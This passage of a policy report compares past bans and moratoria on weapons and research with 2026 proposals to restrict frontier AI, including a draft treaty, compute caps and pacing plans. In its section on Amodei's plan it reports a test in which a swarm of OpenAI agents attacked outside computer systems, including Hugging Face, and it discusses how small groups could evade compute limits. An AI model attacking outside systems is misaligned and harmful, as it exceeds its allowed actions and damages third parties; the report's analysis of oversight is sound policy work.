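But requiring a vote to renew a restriction does not ensure that legislators decide on the restriction itself, because they may be voting on a much larger bill, as Congress does with the Dickey–Wicker rider. To ensure that they do, a sunset clause would have to require a separate vote on the restriction after the review is published.

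## What held and why: the cases compared

The table compares the main restrictions from the eight cases. "Ban" means a permanent ban. The last four columns give the results on the four tests of success, and a dash means the purpose test does not apply.

| Restriction | Form | Planned and actual length | Who had to comply | Verification | Value to them | Substitutes | Compliance | Durability | Effect | Purpose |
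|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Ban | No end; 51 years so far | 189 states | None | Low for most armies | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Poor | Good | Disputed | – |
| Blinding lasers | Ban | No end; 28 years so far | 111 states | None | Low | Dazzlers, guided weapons | Good | Good | Unclear | – |
| Recombinant DNA | Moratorium | Until hazards or safeguards were clearer; 7 months | Scientists, voluntarily | None | High for research | Other experiments | Good | Good | Short delay | Met |
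| Embryo editing, 2015 conditions | Moratorium | No date; 11 years so far | Scientists, voluntarily | None | Low so far | Embryo testing | One known breach | Good | Unclear | Not met |
| Embryo editing, Oviedo Convention | Ban | No end; 29 years since signing | About 30 European states | National regulators | Low so far | Embryo testing | No known breach | Good | Unclear | – |
| Embryo editing, US rider | Annual rider | 1 year at a time; 11 years so far | The FDA and applicants | FDA control of trials | Low until recently | Embryo testing | Good | Good | Probable since 2025 | – |
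| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Moratorium | 1 year; under 3 years | Three powers | Own instruments | High | Few | Good until 1961 | Mixed | Delay only | Failed |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Ban | No end; 63 years so far | Treaty members | Detection from abroad | High | Underground tests | Good | Good | Moved tests underground | – |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Moratorium | 9 months; 34 years so far | United States | Sensor network | Moderate | Simulation | Good | Outlasted its law | Probable | Partly met |
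| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Ban | No end; never in force | Signatories, in part | Sensor network | Moderate to high | Simulation | No open test by a signatory | Not in force | Probable | – |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | Moratorium | 60 days; 12 months | 39 researchers, voluntarily | None | High for research | Studies of natural strains | Good | Overran | Short delay | Partly met |
| Pathogen research, 2014 and 2025 | Moratoria | Until a new policy; 3 years, then 19 months so far | Scientists with federal money | Grant records | High for research | Few | Disputed | First ended, second overran | Stopped some projects | Partly met |
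| Facial recognition, local bans | Ban | No end; under 2 years in Virginia and New Orleans, longer elsewhere | Police | Public records, press | High | Searches by other forces | Some evasion | Mixed | Far fewer searches | – |
| Facial recognition, California | Moratorium | 3 years; 3 years | Police with body cameras | Lawsuits | Low | Other footage | No known breach | Good | Little | Failed |
| Commercial whaling | Moratorium | Review by 1990; about 40 years so far | Members that did not object | National reporting | High for a few | Other meat and oils | Mixed | Outlasted its review | Probable | Disputed |
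| Antarctic mining | Ban | No end; 28 years so far | Treaty members | Inspections allowed | Low | Mines elsewhere | Good | Good | Little so far | – |
| Embryo research funding | Annual rider | 1 year at a time; 30 years so far | Scientists with federal money | Grant rules | High for research | Private money | Good | Good | Moved work to private funding | – |

Most of the restrictions compared here survived, partly because proposals that failed at the start rarely leave a record. Survival is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation. Rows where an explanation predicts the wrong result are more useful.

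### Seven explanations

**Low usefulness** is the explanation with the most support from research on weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviewed 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and concluded that military value matters most. Medieval popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but armies adopted it anyway because it worked. The laser and Antarctic mining cases in the table fit this explanation well.

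Nuclear testing fits it worst. Weapons laboratories needed tests to develop new designs, yet three powers gave up testing in the atmosphere. China later stopped testing altogether, although it probably had more to gain from further tests than the United States did.

People have also passed up valuable civilian technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It estimates that cooling the planet could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments. The biggest doubt about these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is who could have captured the benefits. Cooling the planet, for example, would help billions of people but might not make money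 for whoever did it.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is harder to dismiss because identifiable companies stood to lose so much. A 2010 law extending the lives of nuclear plants offered them about €73 billion in extra profits, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023). The government reversed course after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last plants closed in 2023 despite high energy costs.

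The government did not need the German companies' agreement. A government can impose losses on companies, scientists or police, but nobody can easily impose them on a nuclear-armed state. A technology's usefulness therefore matters most when states are restricting themselves.

**A clear line** helps everyone recognise a violation. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans on a weapon usually did better than rules allowing it in some circumstances. Of the three agreements on their list that only regulated a weapon's use, those on submarines and landmines failed, and the one on incendiary weapons had mixed results.

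The 1958 test moratorium fits worst. Its rule was simple, and nobody doubted that the Soviet explosions of 1961 broke with it. Khrushchev resumed testing because he wanted to, and a clearer text would not have changed that.

Some bans that seem simple also have complicated definitions. The cluster munitions treaty forbids the weapons "under any circumstances", but its definition exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions that also meet four other technical conditions. Australia made sure the final wording would let it keep one of its artillery shells. Such a treaty can still stigmatise a weapon, but its scope is less clear than it first appears.

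**Verification** cannot explain most of the successes, because few restrictions have much of it. Outside nuclear arms control, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major post-war arms agreements with verification requirements: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a since-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The ban on blinding lasers fits this explanation worst, because nobody inspects for them, yet no one has shown that an army has used one in war since the ban.

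Scharre and Lamberth think a ban's success depends on whether rivals can detect violations by any means, including their own satellites. This fits the 1963 test ban better than a theory based on inspectors does. Even good instruments leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the numbers of inspections the two sides proposed in the test-ban talks were political judgements rather than seismological ones.

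The technology also affects how much verification governments will agree to. Daley, drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biological equipment, which has many innocent uses and sits among unrelated commercial secrets. If treaties with inspections do better, it may be partly because governments accept inspections mainly where cheating is already easy to see.

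**Having few capable actors** made the recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses easier to organise and helped the United States and the Soviet Union make treaties with each other. Some of those treaties weakened when other countries' weapons became a concern. In 2001 the United States announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing North Korean and Iranian missiles.

The 1958 moratorium is again the worst fit, because only three governments had to keep it and it still collapsed. By contrast, although many laboratories could edit an embryo by 2018, only one team is known to have started pregnancies with edited embryos. A deal among few parties is easier to reach, but each party has more power to wreck it.

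**Moral revulsion** does not reliably make a ban hold, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest counterexample. Tens of thousands of people worked in it secretly, even though disease may be the most widely condemned weapon of all. Revulsion also doesn't explain the recombinant DNA pause, which held among scientists who were eager to use the technique.

Scharre and Lamberth show that revulsion is also inconsistent. Police may use expanding bullets and tear gas that armies generally may not use against enemy soldiers. They argue that fear of retaliation is often a stronger restraint than disgust. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after hearing that enemy troops were torturing and killing captured soldiers who carried it. Fear of retaliation in kind cannot explain restraint in research, since no laboratory edits embryos to punish another for doing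 so.

Public anger can still push a government to act. Harrison studied six kinds of technology and estimated that protests had raised the chance of restraint by 30–50 percentage points for Europe's halt on genetically modified crops and by 10–30 points for Germany's nuclear phase-out. These figures are little more than informed guesses, because Harrison spent two to four hours researching each case, had taken part in AI protests, and chose cases where protest might have worked. Even so, the crop case is informative because no disaster involving the crops preceded the halt. Dolly the sheep and mad cow disease helped turn opinion against the crops, though neither had anything to do with them.

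The availability of **substitutes** explains the pattern in the table better than most other factors. Weapons laboratories could test underground after 1963 and rely more on simulation after 1992. Armies kept dazzlers, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could have their embryos tested. In Harrison's commercial example, the chemical company DuPont supported global limits on ozone-depleting CFCs once it expected to profit from replacements.

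Whaling is the worst fit for the idea that restrictions hold when substitutes are available. Other meat and oils are plentiful, but Norway, Iceland and Japan spent decades working around the moratorium. Substitutes can also make a restriction look more successful than it is. For example, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty probably kept its members partly because it let them go on testing nuclear weapons underground.

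The idea that bans hold because they are permanent fits Virginia and New Orleans worst, since both repealed open-ended bans within two years. It also doesn't explain the American halt on nuclear testing, which was supposed to last nine months and has lasted 34 years.

Scharre and Lamberth found that legal status had little or no bearing on success. Five of the six outright failures on their list were binding rules, and the sixth was a proposed submarine ban that states never ratified. Three cases of restraint without any explicit agreement succeeded, including the superpowers' decision not to race to deploy anti-satellite weapons. But historians would probably never have noticed an unspoken agreement that failed. Legal status is also different from duration, because a binding law may expire after three years and a voluntary promise may have no end date.

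### Bans for weapons, pauses for research

Simply comparing how long bans and moratoria last would be misleading, because governments often use them for different things. They have tried both on nuclear tests, embryo editing and facial recognition. In the table's other cases, the bans cover two kinds of weapon and Antarctic mining, while the moratoria cover laboratory biology and whaling. A difference in how long these two groups lasted could come from the form of the restriction or from its subject.

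A pause suits a question that people can answer while they wait, such as whether weakened bacteria survive outside a laboratory. Biological weapons were already known to be harmful, so no pause was needed to find that out. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined arms-control and environmental treaties from the 1922 naval limits to the Paris climate agreement. None of them names a condition that would end the treaty entirely.

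Scharre and Lamberth note that successful weapon bans tend to build on earlier ones, as the cluster munitions treaty built on the landmine treaty. Scientists also have a precedent to build on, the 1975 Asilomar conference. Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015), by one of the 18 people who signed that year's appeal in *Science* on embryo editing, moves directly from the appeal to the conference.

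The two groups also respond to different pressures. Armies fear their rivals and have no higher authority to answer to, while scientists depend on employers, journals and funders. The biological weapons ban has lasted much longer than the recombinant DNA pause, but that doesn't show whether a permanent ban on recombinant DNA would have worked. It might have collapsed once the technique could produce insulin.

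### Where governments tried both forms

The three activities that were subject to both bans and moratoria deserve more weight because the activity being restricted stayed the same. Both forms have a mixed record on nuclear testing. The 1992 moratorium survived and the 1963 ban took effect, but the 1958 moratorium collapsed and the 1996 ban never took effect. The two clear successes left weapons laboratories with another way to work, whereas the 1958 moratorium stopped every kind of test at a time when simulation could not replace them. The Cold War had also ended by 1992, but the availability of substitutes still explains the results better than whether the restriction was a ban or a moratorium.

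For embryo editing, criminal penalties seem to matter more than whether a restriction is temporary or permanent. He Jiankui ignored both the 2015 conditions, which were temporary, and China's 2003 standards, which had no end date. Neither made his experiment a crime. Nobody is known to have broken the criminal laws against such experiments in Britain or Germany, though few people there had much reason to try. A moratorium can also look like a ban to scientists. Jennifer Doudna told BioCentury that a moratorium is "of indefinite length and provides no pathway towards possible responsible use".

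Two permanent bans on facial recognition fell quickly, while California's temporary ban lasted its full term. But California had stopped police from using a product that the main manufacturer refused to sell them, while New Orleans had banned a tool its police were using. Several other cities have kept their bans.

These cases offer little evidence that restrictions held because they were permanent. They do not prove that permanence is irrelevant, because the restrictions also differed in scope and lawmakers had reasons for choosing a ban or a moratorium. For example, lawmakers may settle for a moratorium when they lack the votes for a ban, which would make moratoria look weaker than they are. Even then, the voting rule for ending or renewing a restriction may matter more than whether its drafters called it permanent.

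### Are prohibitions getting shorter?

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that bans on technology do not last. He looked for every large-scale ban in the past 1,000 years, counting only official bans by a nation, culture or religious group, and found about 40. Imperial China's ban on ocean-going exploration ships lasted three centuries, and an Italian ban on silk reeling lasted two. A chart of the bans' lengths suggests that later ones were much shorter. Kelly attributes this to technologies now becoming obsolete sooner, so that the bans on them end sooner too.

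But the chart includes only bans that have ended, and that alone could produce the trend. Suppose that in every period half of all bans last 10 years and half last 200. All the bans that began more than 200 years ago have ended, and they lasted 105 years on average. Of those that began more recently, only the 10-year bans have ended, so the average on the chart falls to 10 years even though new bans last as long as old ones did.

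Every permanent ban in the table that is still in force would be missing from Kelly's chart. A better chart would include them and count the biological weapons ban, for example, as lasting at least 51 years. Kelly's chart cannot show that bans are getting shorter, though they may be.

The underlying cases are uncertain too. Kelly writes that Japan outlawed guns for a century. Scharre and Lamberth say that Japan largely did without them for about 250 years but never officially outlawed them. The government controlled production and paid gunsmiths whether or not they made any guns. With only about 40 cases, a few disagreements like this could noticeably change the results.

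Kelly also concludes that a ban can only postpone a technology. Even if that is true, it is no objection to a moratorium, which is meant to postpone it.

### Does any past ban resemble one on general AI?

Sceptics doubt that much can be learned about AI from any of these cases. In *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argues that technologies with many uses across the economy always spread eventually. Harrison summarises his examples: the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out much of the world for almost 300 years, but both later adopted what they had resisted. Scharre and Lamberth, who think narrower limits on military AI are possible, add that "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas". They compare "no AI" to a pledge by nineteenth-century armies to do without industry.

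AI also lacks some of the features that made earlier restraint easier. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists several, including a long development path with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI still lacks the first two, but the public may be more averse to it now than when Maas wrote in 2022, since Finke cites surveys that suggest public support for limits in the United States and Britain.

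*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the blinding laser protocol as a precedent, but that protocol banned a weapon with little military value.

Restrictions on frontier AI may also have to meet a higher standard. AI Impacts points out that the risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, one violation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. By a standard that allows no violations, the Biological Weapons Convention failed when the Soviet Union broke it.

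Harrison replies that Suleyman is comparing AI with the wrong technologies. Individual inventors developed the telephone and the printing press, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI. Those companies are easier to find and regulate than scattered inventors. Harrison adds that a short delay could be valuable even if every technology spreads eventually.

This is good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that companies and governments will want it. The same companies have a great deal to gain from AI, and governments that see it as a contest with rivals may not want to stop them. Germany, by contrast, could close profitable power stations without giving another country a military advantage.

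The sceptics are right that no row in the table matches general AI in every column. Nuclear testing comes closest, because a few rival powers did it and valued it highly. But the most successful restrictions on testing left governments another way to maintain or improve their weapons, and Harrison acknowledges that frontier AI models have no obvious substitute.

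## Restrictions proposed and tried for frontier AI

No government has stopped frontier AI development, and no company has stopped for long. Since 2023, people have proposed restrictions with a minimum term, restrictions that end when certain conditions are met, and a treaty with no end date. In 2026, AI companies and the American government tried a few restraints, most of them voluntary or brief.

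### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

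No laboratory appears to have paused because of the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would have had to stop too. The letter did propose a use for the time, but the laboratories would have been writing rules for dangers that their models mostly did not yet show, whereas the scientists who paused recombinant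 DNA work in 1974 had named particular experiments and hazards.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the same institute organised a shorter appeal, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories would lift it only once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

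This appeal set no minimum or maximum length for the prohibition. It also aimed at a future technology, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped work on the next generation of models. Companies could therefore accept the prohibition and keep improving their products until someone decided that the next model came too close to superintelligence. The statement did not name anyone to decide this or to judge whether the two conditions had been met.

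Lawmakers have since tried to turn the idea into law (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a Department of AI. Their proposal would imprison violators for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

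In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Neither proposal has become law. Several world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026. Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, Future of Life Institute).

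### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the treaty and try to bring in every other country. It limits new training runs by the total number of operations they use:

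- above 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion operations), nobody may train a model
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring
- below 10^22 FLOP, developers may do as they like.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much training compute as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using models that already existed.

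Governments would enforce the limits by finding the world's existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory and moving large groups of chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access to the chips at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

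Outside these facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them could pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A small group could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and break the ban itself.

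Limits on compute would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability level that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require only 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. A single invention can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by about sevenfold.

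The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could check on them by interviewing them, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. For training runs in the middle band, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of secret research.

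The treaty would have no end date. It would be reviewed every three years, and members would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the Biological Weapons Convention. MIRI still intends the restrictions to end, and its suggested conditions for ending them include several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. MIRI thinks reaching that point could take decades.

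The proposal is therefore intended as a moratorium, but like a permanent ban it would continue by default, unless members agreed that the conditions had been met. MIRI accepts that governments do not currently want such a treaty and suggests beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company would still stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition depends on the company's own belief, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a published commitment.

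That April, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and later it released a scaled-back version, Fable 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, which forced Anthropic to disable both, as Andrea Miotti (2026) describes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The models returned on 1 July, after the government had kept two of the most capable AI models in the world out of use for 19 days without a new law or a treaty. But the restriction applied to the use of finished models and did not require Anthropic to stop training their successors.

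In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warned that once AI systems could do AI research, progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

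The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if the world needed one. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that this would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, explained the choice of word by comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

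The American government's main response was an agreement that did not slow anything. On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment, during training and afterwards
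- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Despite its name, the accord has no special rules for superintelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title refers to AI in general. The companies agreed to control and audit their work, but none of the accord's four layers obliges them to halt it, and the accord creates no new legal requirements.

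Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei's two essays describe what he would like to happen next. In September he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was that during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

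He proposed starting with outside evaluators working inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. AI companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of cooperation would be legally difficult. The United States would also seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

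The November essay turned these ideas into principles for an American law. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. The government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Amodei also proposed a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. AI companies already use their models to write code and improve the next generation, and a better model can do more of this work. Under the proposal, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, though its researchers could still use the old model. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

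Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary.

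He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Others were less sure that the pause set Anthropic back. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and now needed its chips for the later stages of training them, which would have made it a convenient time to pause. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. The evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to settle the question if they can see how the company uses its chips and are free to publish what they find.

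### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long Amodei's measures would postpone certain milestones (Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
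|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
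| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

Research continues during a waiting period, because the company uses its best older model, which is only slightly worse. Each new generation therefore arrives a little late, and over several generations these delays can add up to more than a single waiting period.

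The six-week delay barely changes the forecast because it happens only once and Anthropic's researchers can spend those weeks improving their methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Amodei may still be right that six weeks is a large sacrifice for Anthropic, since a company can lose much of its lead over its rivals without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

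The estimates are uncertain. Lifland's are medians from wide ranges. His estimates for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so it would probably achieve less. Both sets of results come from the same group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Even so, they are a problem for Amodei's argument. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A 126-day delay is about a third of a year. The waiting period is only one of his five principles, and an agency could lengthen it, but he has not published a combination of measures that clearly adds up to a year.

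### Whether to prohibit, pause, slow down or race

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He argues that no known method would let people control AI systems far smarter than themselves, and that research on control is falling further behind. Under his proposal, the United States would pass its own prohibition first and then seek an international agreement, backed by export controls and sanctions against any country that tried to build superintelligence.

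He thinks such an agreement would be practical to monitor for now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The data centres that train powerful models use as much electricity as small cities and are visible from space. But chips and algorithms are improving, and within a few years a project might be small enough to hide.

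Miotti replies to people who think a treaty is unrealistic that they once said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in conflict since 1945. But that record only shows restraint in using the weapons, which nine countries have built. Since he believes that merely building superintelligence could be fatal, a treaty with the same record would not be good enough.

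The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI development and negotiate. In July 2026 six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland writes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown, modeled on either the group's plan or MIRI's treaty. Under Lifland's proposal, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.

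Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits will be enormous, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Lifland doubts that a slowdown within the United States could achieve this. He expects alignment to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work will be enough. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will pressure its rivals to match them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes those rivals to go faster by building ever more powerful models, and that its own standards are "still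 woefully inadequate".

Sacks and Trump reject any slowdown. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks AI companies should police themselves. Sacks helped write the administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, which treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security. On this view, the country that leads in AI will have great economic and military advantages, and China would not stop even if the United States did, so slowing down would only give China the lead.

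That argument is strong against a long American pause. MIRI itself estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and Amodei puts the usual American lead at no more than 6–12 months. It is weaker against brief delays such as Anthropic's, which fit within that lead. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

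The argument against a joint slowdown depends on what China would accept. If James Lewis is right that China expects to manage the risks without slowing down, a deal will be hard to reach. The two governments have at least begun to cooperate. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes their steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, announced during a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline would help them deal with accidents but would not commit either government to slowing down.

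## Which design features carry over to frontier AI

If the United States and China agreed to restrict frontier AI, they would still have to decide what to forbid, how to check on each other and when to lift the restrictions. Earlier restrictions offer tested answers to some of these questions, but other answers depended on facts about microbes, lasers or bombs that do not hold for software.

### Three ways to draw the line

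The 1963 nuclear test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention are both fairly clear about what they forbid, but the test ban forbids a physical event, while the convention forbids activities based on their purpose. An AI rule could also be based on purpose, or on what a system can do or how much computing was used to train it.

A rule based on purpose works for microbes because a government that grows anthrax for a weapon knows that it is doing so. A company might create superintelligence by accident while trying to build a better coding assistant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the blinding laser protocol likewise does not try to stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. Its draft treaty therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above its compute limits is an attempt to build superintelligence,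 whatever the developer intended.

A rule that limits a model's capabilities comes closest to addressing what people fear. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when the dangerous system already exists and someone could copy it. Rules on gain-of-function research have the same weakness because they depend on results nobody has seen yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot reveal a danger nobody thought to test for.

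Training compute can be estimated before a run begins, and inspectors can check the estimate, but it is only a proxy for danger. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. A compute threshold can also miss gains from training an existing model further, using a large model to teach a small one, or giving a finished model more computing time for each answer, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

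Al Ramiah and colleagues would set a compute cap that triggers the rule and use capability tests to adjust the cap. If a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute, regulators would lower the cap. This is probably the best limit available, but a cap that keeps changing is less clear than a ban on nuclear explosions.

### How quickly a compute cap wears out

Suppose a treaty caps training at *C* operations, and a dangerous system would need *R* times that much today. If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, the same system will need *RC*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. It fits under the cap once *g*^*t* equals *R*, which happens after

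*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

With *R* = 100, that takes about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and two years if *g* is 10.

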